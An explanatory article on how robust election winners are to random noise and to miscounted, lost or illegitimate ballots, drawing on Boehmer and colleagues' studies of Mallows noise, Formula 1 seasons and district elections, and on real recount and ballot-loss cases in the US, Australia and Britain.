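Fixing the total number of swaps is awkward, because nobody knows how many accidental changes an election contains. Mallows noise, named after a statistical model from 1957, changes each ballot independently. It replaces a ranking $v$ with a ranking $v'$ with probability

$$\frac{\phi^{\,d(v,v')}}{Z},$$

where $d$ is the swap distance, $\phi$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. At $\phi = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\phi = 1$ every ranking is equally likely. With three candidates and $\phi = 0.5$, a ballot stays the same 38% of the time. Each of the two rankings one swap away has a 19% chance, each of the two rankings two swaps away has 9.5%, and the complete reversal has 4.8%.

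The same $\phi$ has different effects on short and long ballots, so Boehmer and colleagues rescale it in the 2022 paper. Their noise level is the expected number of swaps divided by $m(m-1)/4$, the number expected if the ballot became completely random. With ten candidates, a level of 0.1 means 2.25 swaps per ballot on average.

The 50%-winner threshold is the smallest tested noise level at which the original winner wins less than half the time. The table gives approximate probabilities for the 100-voter election under plurality, where *a* beats *b* by 51 to 39.

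| Noise level | Average swaps per ballot | Chance that *a* wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 97% |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 56% |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 44% |

The threshold is 0.4 if these are the levels tested. Candidate *a* falls so quickly because 51 voters rank *b* just below *a*, while the other 49 rank *a* last. Swaps near the top of the ballots usually help *b* and rarely help *a*. Under Borda, *b* wins the original election and would still win about 99% of the time at a noise level of 0.4.

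The 50% cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but it makes little difference. In a collection of synthetic elections, thresholds based on 25% and 75% typically had correlations of 0.85 to 0.95 with the 50% threshold. A more important assumption is that voters' errors are independent. Hogrebe points out that group dynamics or large-scale influence could make many votes change together, which this model leaves out.

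A candidate's winning probability under Mallows noise is a weighted average of their winning probabilities at each swap distance. Hogrebe reports that the two kinds of probability are equally hard to compute, so both are #P-hard under plurality and Borda. But Mallows noise is much faster to sample because the computer can treat each ballot separately. Boehmer and colleagues found that the two methods ranked elections by robustness almost identically, with correlations between 0.98 and 0.99 for all five rules they tested.

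### Eight hundred synthetic elections

In *Winner Robustness via Swap- and Shift-Bribery* (2021), Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues applied random swaps to 800 artificial elections, each with ten candidates and 100 voters. In some elections, every ranking was equally likely. In others, voters clustered around a shared ranking, copied earlier voters, or ranked candidates by their distance from the voter on a line, in a square or in some other space.

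This experiment measured noise as a share of all possible swaps. Each ballot has 45 possible swaps and there are 4,500 in total, so a share of 0.05 means 225 swaps. Completely random ballots would reach a share of about 0.5, so a threshold here is equivalent to one about twice as large on the later noise scale. The program tested shares of 0.05, 0.1 and so on, and left out elections with tied winners.

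Borda winners were usually harder to unseat than plurality winners. Under Borda, 230 of the 800 elections had a 50%-winner threshold of 0.45, close to the point where the original ballots stop mattering. Each other threshold occurred fewer than 90 times. Under plurality, the thresholds were spread more evenly, with about 110 elections at 0.1 and a similar number at 0.45.

Boehmer and colleagues give two reasons why small changes to votes can unseat a plurality winner. First, a losing candidate may be second on many ballots and overtake the winner after a few swaps, as *b* does in the 100-voter election. Second, the winner has the most first places to lose, and few chances to gain new ones if most other voters rank that candidate low. Under Borda, a random swap is about as likely to give a candidate a point as to take one away.

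Random swaps also disturb first places more than they disturb whole rankings. If Mallows noise reverses 5% of the pairs on each ballot on average, about 21% of ballots with ten candidates get a new first choice. The share is about 12% with five candidates and 34% with 20. This helps explain why, in the 2020 version of the study, which also tested elections of these sizes, plurality winners became much less robust as the number of candidates grew, while Borda winners became only slightly less robust. With 20 candidates, most elections had a plurality threshold of 0.15 or less.

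The score gap was a poor predictor of these thresholds. Plurality winners who led by ten votes had thresholds anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4. The gap closely matched the fewest swaps needed to unseat the winner, as expected, because the two never differ by more than a factor of two. But neither measure reflects which way random changes tend to push the result.

Two elections under Borda illustrate this. Both came from the model in which voters copy earlier ones.

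| Winner's points | Runner-up's points | Effect of random swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 577 | 575 | The runner-up wins most elections after about 56 swaps |
| 707 | 703 | The original winner falls below 50% only after about 1,350 swaps |

In the first election, 56 swaps is about one for every two ballots. In the second, the original winner was still the most likely to win after 1,800 swaps. A lead two points larger could not alone explain this difference.

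Large leads were more informative. Under plurality, every winner with a lead of more than about 25 votes had a threshold above 0.2, although some had a noticeable chance of losing after 10% of the possible swaps. Under Borda, winners who led by more than 50 points were very secure. Those who led by about 20 points sometimes lost after a few swaps but usually remained the most likely winners. Those who led by less than ten points could be secure or fragile.

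The main threat to the winner can be a candidate who finished well behind the runner-up. In one plurality election, the candidate who had finished seventh became the most likely winner after about 10% of the possible swaps. That candidate had the highest Borda score by a wide margin, which means many voters ranked them near the top without putting them first. Borda scores didn't explain every case, however. In some pairs of elections, the leading candidates had similar plurality and Borda scores, but the two elections reacted very differently to noise.

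How secure the winner was also depended on the type of electorate. Winners were fragile when ballots were completely random and secure when nearly all voters agreed. The number of elections at each threshold therefore depends on which models the researchers included, and doesn't show how often real winners are fragile. The 2022 paper applies the same noise to Formula 1 seasons and to elections held in districts.

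### Five rules and a divided electorate

The 2022 paper also compares five rules on new synthetic elections with ten candidates and 100 voters. The researchers generated each ballot by adding Mallows noise to a ranking shared by all voters in that election. They created 500 elections at each of 16 noise levels, from identical ballots to completely random ones. They then added more noise to each election to find the 50%-winner threshold.

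Copeland and Borda produced the most robust winners at every level of disagreement, followed by Bucklin, then IRV, then plurality. The differences were largest when the original ballots were completely random, with an average threshold of about 0.4 under Copeland, Borda and Bucklin, and about 0.2 under IRV and plurality.

Boehmer and colleagues conclude that winners are safest under rules that take the full rankings into account. Under such rules, the original scores show when a candidate is close to winning. In the first 99-voter election, *b* is a hidden threat under both plurality and Bucklin, because one swap among *a*'s supporters gives *b* the win. Candidate *a* can't easily recover under either rule because *a* is last on all the other ballots. Under Borda, *a* can regain a point by moving up from last to second-last.

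The order of the rules changes when the electorate has two opposed camps. To create the camps, the researchers reversed each ballot with a probability of 30% or 50%. In the simplest case, 52 voters rank ten candidates from $c_1$ to $c_{10}$, and the other 48 rank them in the opposite order. Candidate $c_1$ has a majority of first places and wins under all five rules.

Under plurality and IRV, the only serious rival to $c_1$ is $c_{10}$, the other camp's favourite. Moving $c_{10}$ above $c_1$ on one of the 52 ballots takes nine swaps if $c_{10}$ just moves to the top, and at least 17 if the two trade places. Random noise rarely produces either change. Under Copeland, the main threat is $c_2$, who beats everyone except $c_1$ and is next to $c_1$ on every ballot.

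Each swap narrows the gap between $c_1$ and $c_2$ by two votes, so $c_2$ needs just over half as many swaps as the difference between the two camps. That difference is four here, so two swaps produce a tie and a third gives $c_2$ a win. Boehmer and colleagues instead state that $c_2$ needs as many swaps as the full difference, which would be four.

If noise swapped each pair of neighbouring candidates on about a fifth of the ballots, $c_2$ would beat $c_1$ head to head about a third of the time. Under plurality, $c_{10}$ would overtake $c_1$ only about 18% of the time. Beating $c_1$ doesn't always make $c_2$ the Copeland winner, since $c_2$ may lose to another candidate, but it does end $c_1$'s clear lead.

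With half the ballots reversed, Copeland, Borda and Bucklin winners were even slightly safer in completely random electorates than in sharply divided ones. Boehmer and colleagues count this in favour of those three rules. They think the result in a divided electorate ought to look fragile, because it depends only on which camp is slightly larger. By that argument, a rule with more robust winners isn't always better, because its winners may look more secure than the voters' preferences justify.

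### Replacing whole ballots at random

The ranking of the voting rules also depends on the kind of noise. *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (Heilman, 2022) studies large elections in which every ranking of the candidates is equally likely and each ballot has a small chance of being replaced by a random one. The table gives the estimated probability that the winner changes.

| Rule | Three candidates, 1% of ballots replaced | Three candidates, 10% replaced | Four candidates, 10% replaced |
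|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 6.6% | 20.9% | 25.1% |
| Borda | 6.6% | 21.4% | 25.5% |
| IRV | 7.8% | 22.5% | 29.5% |
| Ranked pairs | 9.6% | 24.3% | – |
| Copeland | 11.7% | 24.3% | 31.2% |

When random ballots replace some of the votes, plurality winners are the most stable and Copeland winners the least, almost the reverse of the order under Mallows noise. A replacement ballot puts a random candidate first, so a candidate gains nothing from being second on many of the original ballots. Replacement also affects first places no more often than the rest of the ranking, whereas a few swaps on a long ballot can change the first place and leave most of the ranking intact.

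Ties may also contribute to Copeland's poor result. In about 9% of large random elections with three candidates, each candidate wins one head-to-head contest and loses the other, so Copeland ties all three. If a program breaks such ties at random, the winner can change even if the ballots stay the same. Boehmer and colleagues avoid this by counting every tied candidate as a winner.

The result for plurality now has a proof for three candidates. For years mathematicians had conjectured that plurality preserves the winner best among all rules that give each candidate an equal chance and no voter much influence, if votes are independent and uniformly random. *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (2026) states this as a theorem for three candidates. If a share $\rho$ of the votes is left alone and the rest become random, the chance that plurality elects the same candidate in a large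 election is

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{3}{4\pi^2}\left(\arccos(-\rho)^2 - \arccos(\rho/2)^2\right).$$

With 10% of votes replaced, $\rho$ is 0.9 and the formula gives 79.1%, which matches the 20.9% chance of a change in the table.

Heilman had already proved that if plurality is the most stable rule overall, Borda is the most stable among rules that never elect a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest. The new theorem therefore also implies that Borda is the most stable rule in that group when there are three candidates. Plurality is not in the group because it can elect such a candidate when two similar candidates split a majority.

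In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) reach a similar conclusion about Borda by studying a different kind of error. In "virtual democracy", a computer predicts how people would vote on a decision and applies a voting rule to the predictions. They prove that Borda is likely to give the same result on noisy predictions as on people's true preferences, and that no rule in a large family based on head-to-head majorities, which includes Copeland, is robust in this sense.

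## Random noise applied to Formula 1 seasons and district elections

In the 2022 paper, Boehmer and colleagues also applied Mallows noise to real results from Formula 1 seasons, Polish town councils and British general elections. They again measured how secure each winner was by the 50%-winner threshold, which runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (completely random rankings).

Each "vote" in these data is either a Formula 1 race, which ranks the drivers in finishing order, or an electoral district, which ranks the parties by their local results. Boehmer and colleagues used districts rather than individual voters because people in large elections rarely rank all the parties on their ballots. The party at the top of a district's ranking wins its seat, and the party with the most seats wins overall. One swap exchanges two drivers or two parties that are next to each other in a single race's or district's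 ranking.

The rankings leave out drivers who did not start or finish a race and parties that did not stand in a district. The noise reorders the names in a ranking but does not add missing ones.

### Champions by a point

The Formula 1 data cover 38 seasons, from 1981 to 2018, each with 15 to 21 races. Boehmer and colleagues scored each season with the points table used at the time.

| Seasons | Points for first place, second place and so on |
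|---|---|
| 1981–1990 | 9, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 (only a driver's 11 best results count) |
| 1991–2002 | 10, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 2003–2009 | 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 2010–2018 | 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 1 |

The Formula 1 seasons had an average threshold of 0.36, and eight were below 0.1. Most of the synthetic elections that Boehmer and colleagues generated to compare voting rules had more secure winners than these seasons. This is surprising because Formula 1 awards points for several places in each race, and rules that do so usually produce more secure winners than plurality does.

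In 2007, Kimi Räikkönen won the Formula 1 championship by one point over two rivals. At a noise level of 0.0025, which makes about five random swaps over the season, he loses the title 22% of the time. Of the season's 357 possible single swaps, 20 (5.6%) would lose him the title. These swaps are near the top of the finishing order, because the first three places are two points apart. Further down, a swap changes a driver's score by at most one point. At worst, that normally produces a tie, which counts as a win for Räikkönen.

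A driver's record can make a narrow lead even less secure, as it did in the 1994 season. Michael Schumacher beat Damon Hill by one point. He won eight of the 16 races, came second in two and is missing from the rankings of the other six, so only 12 swaps involve him.

| Swap | Number of such swaps | Change in Schumacher's points |
|---|---|---|
| From first to second | 8 | −4 |
| From second to third | 2 | −2 |
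| From second to first | 2 | +4 |

Any one of the first ten swaps makes Hill champion. The 12 swaps take an average of 2⅓ points each from Schumacher, more than twice his lead. Only 7.4% of all possible swaps in the season involve either driver, so most random changes do not affect the title race. Even so, Hill wins more often than Schumacher by a noise level of 0.0275 and stays ahead at higher levels.

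Boehmer and colleagues write that one could say such a champion "won more by luck or accident than by merit". That is harsh on a driver who won eight of the ten races he finished. Random swaps hurt him because they can't improve on a first place or add him to the six races he is missing from, while a rival with more second and third places has more to gain.

In 1988, too, the runner-up soon became the more likely winner as noise increased. In two other close seasons, 1981 and 2007, the champion and at least one rival soon had about the same chance of winning, and more noise did not separate them. In 2008 and 2016, also close seasons, the champion's chances fell early but remained clearly the highest, which Boehmer and colleagues interpret as a fragile win with solid support.

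Larger points leads were safer on average, but the gap alone is a poor way to compare one close season with another. The champion led by three points in 1988 and by only one in 2008, yet the 2008 champion was more secure. Across all 38 seasons, the correlation between the points gap and the threshold was 0.66, so a straight-line relationship with the gap would account for about 44% of the variation in thresholds (0.66 squared).

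Part of the mismatch may come from changes in the points tables. Finishing first instead of second in a race earned three extra points in 1988 and seven in 2016. The three-point lead in 1988 therefore equalled that difference, while the five-point lead in 2016 was smaller than it. Measuring each lead in race wins instead of points might raise the correlation.

Borda scores, which also count lower finishing places, help to explain the results at higher noise levels. With enough noise, a driver whose Borda score is much higher than everyone else's becomes the most likely champion. Small leads are less informative. The 1988 runner-up, who led by four Borda points, soon became the favourite as noise increased, but a 1981 rival who led by nine did not.

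### Polish councils with one seat in it

In 2014, Polish towns with up to 100,000 inhabitants elected their councils by plurality in 15, 21 or 23 districts, depending on the town's size. Boehmer and colleagues analysed 1,317 of these elections, leaving out towns where fewer than three parties stood in the average district. In 124 towns, two or more parties tied for the most seats.

The winners in the other 1,193 towns were usually secure. Their average threshold was 0.78. Only 98 had a threshold below 0.5, and seven of those were below 0.2.

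Ozorków was one of the closer elections, with a threshold of 0.22. The largest party led by one seat on a council of 15. In four districts it came first and its closest rival came second, so swapping the two in any one of those districts would move a seat to the rival and put it ahead. Any other single swap would at most produce a tie. The district rankings allow 87 swaps in all, so one random swap has a 4/87 (4.6%) chance of unseating the winner.

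The largest party in Księżpol also led by one seat, but random noise hardly threatened it. A winner with such a small lead can be secure if it stands in more districts than its rivals. Suppose a party stands in all 15 districts and wins six, while its closest rival stands in only five and wins all of them. The rival already holds every seat it could win, so swaps can only reduce its total.

Boehmer and colleagues describe the opposite case. Suppose there are 15 districts. Party *c* is the only one standing in seven of them, and in the other eight *d* comes first and *c* second. Party *d* wins by eight seats to seven, but any swap makes *c* the winner. The noise cannot help *d*, because *d* is not standing in the other seven districts.

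These examples make the average of 0.78 harder to interpret. A party that stands everywhere can remain the most likely winner even at a noise level of 1, when the rankings contain no information about how people voted. A high threshold can therefore reflect where the parties put up candidates as well as how much support they had. Boehmer and colleagues stop their graphs at a noise level of 0.5 because beyond that the altered elections are less and less like the original.

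In the Polish data, the correlation between the seat gap and the threshold was only 0.48, so the seat gap accounts for about 23% of the variation in the threshold. Wałcz, like Ozorków and Księżpol, had a one-seat lead, and its threshold was 0.1. Larger leads were not always safe either. In Oświęcim, the largest party was three seats ahead but lost 10% of the time after an average of nine swaps. A reader can distinguish these cases with the district rankings but not with the seat totals alone.

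Tied elections also responded differently to noise. As noise increased, the tied parties' chances changed in much the same way in some towns, but in others one party's chances fell much faster, which suggests that the other had a stronger position. Boehmer and colleagues propose this comparison as a possible way to break ties, but it might favour whichever party stood in more districts.

### The British election of February 1974

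The British data cover the 12 general elections from 1974 to 2019, each with 635 to 659 districts. The largest party led the second-largest by 118 seats on average. In all but the two 1974 elections, the threshold was at least 0.9, so the largest party kept its position until the rankings were almost completely random.

| Election | Labour's lead in seats | 50%-winner threshold |
|---|---|---|
| February 1974 | 4 | 0.07 |
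| October 1974 | 42 | 0.5 |

In February, Labour won 301 seats and the Conservatives 297. The threshold of 0.07 corresponds to about 89 random swaps across the 635 districts. With about 13 swaps, Labour already loses first place 11.7% of the time.

Random swaps in that election tend to favour the Conservatives, whose Borda score was 95 points higher than Labour's. Two districts show how this can happen. In Llanelli, Labour came first and the Conservatives second, so swapping them cuts Labour's lead by two seats. In Cheadle, the Conservatives came first, the Liberals second and Labour third, so swapping the first two moves a seat from the Conservatives to the Liberals and increases Labour's lead by only one.

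A briber would instead start with the closest seats. Two seats moving from Labour to the Conservatives would have left the parties tied on 299. Labour's narrowest leads over the Conservatives were 115 votes in Sowerby and 203 in Stockport North, according to Election Polling, a website that lists the winning majority in every district. The vote totals come from UK Parliament's *February 1974 General Election*.

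| District | Labour | Conservative | Voters who would have to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sowerby | 14,492 | 14,377 | 58 |
| Stockport North | 16,948 | 16,745 | 102 |
| **Total** | | | **160** |

If those 160 people had voted Conservative instead of Labour, the Conservatives would have won both seats by one vote each. The 160 were about 0.0005% of the 31.3 million people who voted.

A tie takes even fewer voters if seats involving other parties can also change hands. Labour beat the Welsh nationalists in Carmarthen by three votes, according to RGS History's *1974, Part One* (2016), so two voters switching would have cost Labour the seat. The Liberals beat the Conservatives in Bodmin by nine, so five voters switching would have given the Conservatives that seat. With Sowerby's 58, that makes 65 voters for a tie at 299 seats each. This plan changes the result in three districts instead of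 two, so the plan with the fewest voters is not the one with the fewest changed districts.

The count also depends on who belongs to which party. Election Polling lists the Speaker of the House of Commons separately, which reduces the Conservatives to 296 seats. Switching Sowerby and Stockport North from Labour to the Conservatives would then leave Labour ahead by 299 to 298, and a tie would require two more voters in Carmarthen. ARK, a research resource run by Northern Ireland's two universities, points out that the seven Ulster Unionists elected in February had left the Conservative ranks. Counted as Conservatives, they would have made that party the largest, with 304 seats. Random swaps between parties do not address such questions of membership.

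A tie would have left both sides short of the 318 seats needed for a majority. Boehmer and colleagues suggest that the fragility of Labour's victory may be why coalition talks failed. According to ARK, those talks were between the Conservatives and the Liberals, and Labour formed a minority government after they broke down, so Labour's narrow lead in seats was at most an indirect cause.

### Fifty-eight voters or ten thousand

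The noise model does not account for how many votes separated two parties in a district. Exchanging Labour and the Conservatives counts as one swap in both Sowerby, where it would have taken 58 voters, and Llanelli, where it would have taken 10,723.

The model even makes Llanelli the more likely of the two to change hands. If a ranking contains $m$ parties, Mallows noise leaves the first one in place with probability

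$$\frac{1}{1 + \phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^{m-1}}.$$

At a given noise level, a district with more parties has a larger $\phi$ and more parties that could come first. The table applies the formula at a noise level of 0.07, the threshold for February 1974.

| District | Parties standing | Winner's lead | Voters who would have to switch | Chance that the seat changes hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sowerby | 3 | 115 | 58 | 5.2% |
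| Stoke-on-Trent North | 2 | 12,459 | 6,230 | 3.5% |
| Llanelli | 5 | 21,445 | 10,723 | 8.4% |

At this level, about 35 of the 635 seats change hands on average, and a safe seat is as likely to change hands as a marginal one with the same number of parties. This doesn't realistically represent errors or changes of mind, because real leads vary far too much. In the 2024 general election, 46 seats had a winning margin below 2% of the vote, while about two-thirds had a margin of 10% or more, according to the House of Commons Library's *A large rise in marginal seats*.

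Only Labour and the Conservatives stood in Stoke-on-Trent North, and the method leaves out absent parties, so the Liberals can't win the seat at any noise level. That is reasonable if the noise represents counting errors, since nobody can miscount votes for a party that isn't on the ballot. It is less reasonable if the aim is to judge how a party would do in a repeat election, because the Liberals might then put up a candidate.

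Boehmer and colleagues acknowledge that equal probabilities may not reflect reality. For Formula 1, they suggest making a swap less likely the larger the gap between two drivers' finishing times. The equivalent for districts would be the gap in votes. They chose the unweighted model because it is simpler to compute and because the data needed for weighting are not always available. British district totals are public, however, so a weighted version of this experiment should be possible.

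Weighting by votes would still treat each district as independent, whereas public opinion tends to move many districts in the same direction. If just under 0.15% of the voters in every British district had switched from Labour to the Conservatives in February 1974, only Carmarthen, Bodmin and Sowerby would have changed hands, producing the same tie at 299 seats. This would have taken about 45,000 voters, whereas 65 in the right districts would have been enough. The election was extremely close by either measure, so the low threshold of 0.07 correctly indicates a close result, even though the model behind it is unrealistic.

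The result changed greatly in the eight months before the October election, but the change was far from random, although Boehmer and colleagues cite it as evidence that large numbers of random swaps can happen. Labour gained 18 seats and the Conservatives lost 20. In a uniform swing, every district shifts by the same percentage of the vote. Baston (2014), in *Forty years ago today 1974s second general election*, calculates that such a swing would have given Labour a majority of 25 in October. The actual majority was three, because the Conservatives held 12 seats that they would have lost on the national swing, while Labour gained only one that it would have missed. Districts therefore moved largely together, with some local variation that a model could add to the swing.

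The October threshold of 0.5 describes only Labour's hold on first place and doesn't measure how easily it could have lost control of Parliament. Labour led the Conservatives by 42 seats, and its chance of remaining the largest party stays above 99% until the noise level reaches about 0.1. But it held only 319 seats, one more than it needed for a majority, so losing any two would have ended that majority.

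## Recounts, lost ballots and audits

Officials who discover a problem after an election often know how many ballots it affected but not how voters marked them. If that number is smaller than the bribery distance, the result stands however those ballots were marked. Blom and colleagues give the example of an election with a distance of 1,000, where misreading fewer than 1,000 ballots could not have changed who won.

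If the number of doubtful ballots is at least as large as the distance, they could have changed the result, provided enough of them went the same way. The winner may still be the right one.

### Which distance to use

The right distance depends on what went wrong with the ballots. The ordinary bribery distance applies to misread ballots, the addition-only distance to lost ones and the deletion-only distance to illegitimate ones. In the 100-voter plurality election, where *a* leads *b* by 12 votes, a tie would take at least six misread ballots, 12 lost ones or 12 illegitimate ones.

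An election can have all three problems at once. With $x$ misread, $y$ lost and $z$ illegitimate ballots, a plurality winner with a lead of $G$ votes is safe if

$$2x + y + z < G.$$

Ballots that officials reject because the voter filled them in incorrectly should be treated like lost ballots. They made up 5.91% of all ballots in Australia's 2013 election for the lower house, according to *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins*, far more than the bribery distance in many close seats. For multiple voting, the relevant figure is the number of ballots that would have to be deleted to change the winner. Australian polling places crossed names off separate printed lists, so a person could vote at several of them, and the authorities investigated almost 19,000 apparent cases after the same election. Because the ballots are secret, officials could count the extra votes but could not identify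 which ballots they were.

If officials know something about the doubtful ballots, they can improve on the worst case. Suppose 100 improper ballots turn up in a sealed batch and 40 of them are for the winner. Removing the batch can cut the winner's lead by at most 40 votes.

### How many ballots are miscounted

Wisconsin recounted all its ballots after a state supreme court election in 2011 and again after the presidential election in 2016. *Learning from Recounts* (Ansolabehere, Burden and colleagues) compares the first count with the recount in each reporting unit, usually a ward or a group of wards. It adds up every difference, whichever candidate it helped, and finds that the first count got at least 0.21% of the ballots wrong in 2011 and at least 0.59% in 2016. The table converts those rates into ballots.

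| | 2011 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's lead, first count | 7,316 | 22,617 |
| Winner's lead, recount | 7,004 | 22,748 |
| Change in the lead | 312 | 131 |
| Ballots miscounted, at least | about 3,100 | about 17,500 |
| Bribery distance, first count | 3,658 | 11,309 |

In 2016 the number of miscounted ballots exceeded the bribery distance, yet Donald Trump's lead grew by only 131 votes. Most of the errors involved write-in votes, which poll workers often overlooked on election night. Without write-ins, the error rate was 0.17%, or about 5,000 ballots, and most of those errors cancelled each other out.

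The change in the lead, which is how recounts are usually reported, therefore greatly understates the number of mistakes in the first count. Even the higher figures are minimums, because opposite errors in the same ward cancel out. But the change in the lead is what matters for deciding who won, and in both elections it was a small fraction of the distance.

Counting errors don't always cancel out. In 2011 a county clerk's data-entry mistake left out every vote from the city of Brookfield. Correcting it gained the eventual winner about 7,500 votes, more than his final lead. This happened before the official first count, so the figures in the table don't include it. Ansolabehere and colleagues attribute most differences between the two counts to administrative mistakes like this one, such as miscopying a number, rather than to the method of reading ballots. They also found that scanners counted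 paper ballots more accurately than people did.

*Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count* (Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) is the newest national evidence. It covers post-election checks by 856 local governments in 27 states, which included between 6% and 7% of the votes for each presidential candidate. The checks shifted the net presidential count by about 0.007%. Joe Biden's lead in Georgia, one of the closest states, was about 0.24% of the vote, more than 30 times that shift. Like the change in a recounted lead, the 0.007% is a net figure, so it leaves out errors that cancelled each other.

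### How often a recount changes the winner

The United States held 6,929 statewide general elections from 2000 to 2023, and states recounted 36 of them in full. Three of the 36 recounts changed the winner, according to *An analysis of statewide election recounts, 2000-2023* by FairVote, a group that campaigns for electoral reform.

| Election | Lead before the recount | New winner's lead | Change | Bribery distance before the recount |
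|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington governor, 2004 | 261 | 129 | 390 | 131 |
| Vermont auditor, 2006 | 137 | 102 | 239 | 69 |
| Minnesota US senator, 2008 | 215 | 225 | 440 | 108 |

Recounts changed the lead by an average of 551 votes, or 0.03% of the votes for the top two candidates, and widened it more often than they narrowed it. Most of the change came from ballots that the first count had missed. Both sides gained votes in about two-thirds of the recounts. ABC News' *Don't count on a recount to change the winner in close elections* describes a typical case, in which a voter circles a name instead of filling in the bubble beside it, the machine finds no vote, and a person later accepts the ballot. For errors of this kind, the relevant threshold is the full lead, not half of it.

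Most of the elections behind the rate of one reversal in 2,310 were never close. Of the 36 recounts, 15 began with a lead of 0.1% or less. Three of those changed the winner, and none of the other 21 did. A very small lead therefore leaves real doubt about the result, though 15 cases are too few to give a precise rate.

FairVote recommends automatic recounts for leads up to 0.1%, which it considers enough to catch every race where a reversal is plausible. The Vermont recount moved the lead by 0.11 percentage points, mainly because several towns had recorded their hand counts inaccurately. A shift of that size could reverse a lead just above 0.1%, so small states may need a slightly higher limit.

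Under instant-runoff voting (IRV), a recount trigger based on the last-round margin can miss close elections. In 2013, a last-round margin of four votes led to a recount in the Australian seat of Fairfax. The same trigger could have missed Balmain's 2011 race, where the last-round margin was far larger than the number of voters who would have had to be bribed to change the winner.

### Western Australia's missing ballots

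The 2013 Senate election in Western Australia filled six seats by the single transferable vote (STV). The last two depended on which of two minor candidates was eliminated first at one point in the count. In the first full count, one of them was 14 votes ahead, which gave the seats to Zhenya Wang and Louise Pratt. The electoral commissioner ordered a recount of about 96% of the votes, during which officials found that 1,370 ballots (some sources say 1,375) had disappeared. Among the remaining ballots, the other minor candidate was 12 votes ahead, and the seats went to Wayne Dropulich and Scott Ludlam.

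About a dozen extra ballots could therefore have reversed the declared result, and more than a hundred times that many were missing. In *Australian Electoral Commission v Johnston* (2014), Justice Hayne of the High Court of Australia called it "inevitable" to conclude that losing the ballots had probably affected the result.

Unusually, earlier counts had already recorded how many votes each candidate received from the 1,370 doubtful ballots. Three of the parties argued, and the others did not dispute, that adding those records to the recount would have produced a different result. Wang asked the court to add them and declare him and Pratt elected.

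The court refused on two grounds. First, electoral law forbids evidence of how someone meant to vote if an official error prevented that person from voting, and Hayne held that losing a person's ballot prevents them from voting. Second, a recount must examine every paper afresh, including any whose validity is in dispute, and nobody could examine the lost papers. The court could determine that Dropulich and Ludlam had not been properly elected, but not who had been, so it had to void the election for all six seats. In the new election in April 2014, Wang and Ludlam won seats and Pratt and Dropulich did not, a combination neither count had produced.

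### Votes that nobody could cast in New South Wales

In December 2021, New South Wales used its online voting system, iVote, in its council elections. The system took 671,657 votes, up from 234,401 at the previous state election. It failed twice on election day, and some voters never received the security code they needed to vote.

The NSW Electoral Commission's *iVote system performance issue* (2021) uses two tests to assess how those votes could have affected the results, treating them as ballots to be added. The first compared the number of missing votes in each contest with the smallest gap between candidates at any deciding point in the count. The second estimated probabilities by running 1,000 simulations of each contest. Each simulation added the missing number of ballots, drawn at random from the online votes successfully cast in that contest, and repeated the count.

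| Contest | Missing votes | Smallest gap | Simulations with a different result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempsey | 34 | 1 | 61.0% |
| Singleton | 55 | 3 | 43.2% |
| Shellharbour, Ward A | 54 | 4 | 7.0% |
| Hay | 6 | 4 | 0.7% |
| Kiama | 57 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Parramatta, Rosehill ward | 119 | 5 | 0.1% |
| Albury | 142 | 1 | None |

The smallest gap was a very poor guide to whether missing votes would change who was elected. Albury had 142 missing votes and a smallest gap of one, but none of its simulations changed who was elected. When there are many candidates, the smallest gap is often between two who have no chance of a seat, so it hardly matters which of them is eliminated first. Passing the first test also does not quite prove that a result is safe, because the test ignores how extra ballots change the quota and therefore the value of transferred votes.

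The simulations resemble the winning probabilities in the earlier sections, but they use real ballots and a known number of missing votes instead of an assumed level of noise. They still assume that the people who couldn't vote had the same preferences, on average, as those who could. And even if none of 1,000 simulations changes the result, the true probability of a change could be as high as 0.4%. InnovationAus' *Tech glitch compromised NSW council elections* reports that two researchers, Vanessa Teague and Andrew Conway, found the analysis "not convincing" and concluded that up to 39 of the 122 council results were open to question. Part of the disagreement is probably over whether to consider if the missing votes could have changed a result or how likely they were to change it.

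The commission asked the state's Supreme Court to rule on the three contests with the highest percentages. According to *iVote, the 2021 NSW Government Elections and the Future of Internet Voting* (Miragliotta and Murray, 2022), the judge accepted that few people had lost their vote and that some of them might have cast invalid ballots anyway, but held that the missing votes had "the real potential" to affect at least one seat in each contest. He voided all three elections, including the one in Shellharbour, where 93% of the simulations had left the result unchanged. He couldn't void just one seat in a contest, because under STV each candidate's election affects the transfers that decide the others.

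Singleton voted again in July 2022. Eight of its nine councillors kept their seats, and the ninth lost hers to a candidate who had missed out by a handful of votes in December (Sneddon 2022, *Singleton Has Decided*). That fits the simulations, which had produced only one alternative result there. But seven months had passed and different people may have voted, so we can't tell from the second election who would have won the first.

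### Absentee ballots in North Carolina

In the 2018 election for North Carolina's 9th congressional district, the Republican Mark Harris led the Democrat Dan McCready by 905 votes. The State Board of Elections refused to certify the result after reports about absentee ballots in Bladen and Robeson counties. At a hearing in February 2019, witnesses described how McCrae Dowless, a political operative working for the Harris campaign, had paid people to collect absentee ballots from voters' homes, which state law forbids. One worker admitted filling in races that voters had left blank. Investigators believed the operation might have handled more than 1,000 absentee ballots or request forms.

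The number of ballots needed to produce Harris's lead depends on the kind of error. Altering 453 ballots from McCready to Harris would have been enough, but it would have taken about 905 forged ballots for Harris or 905 discarded ones for McCready. Bladen, at the centre of the scheme, counted fewer than 700 mail ballots in this contest, so removing all of them could not have erased the lead. Discarded ballots might have accounted for the rest, but nobody could establish how many there were.

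State law allows a new election if irregularities affected enough votes to change the outcome, or if they taint the whole election and cast doubt on its fairness. All five board members voted for a new election on the second ground, after Harris himself had called for one, so they didn't have to determine whether enough votes had been affected. Dan Bishop, a different Republican, won the new election that September by about two percentage points.

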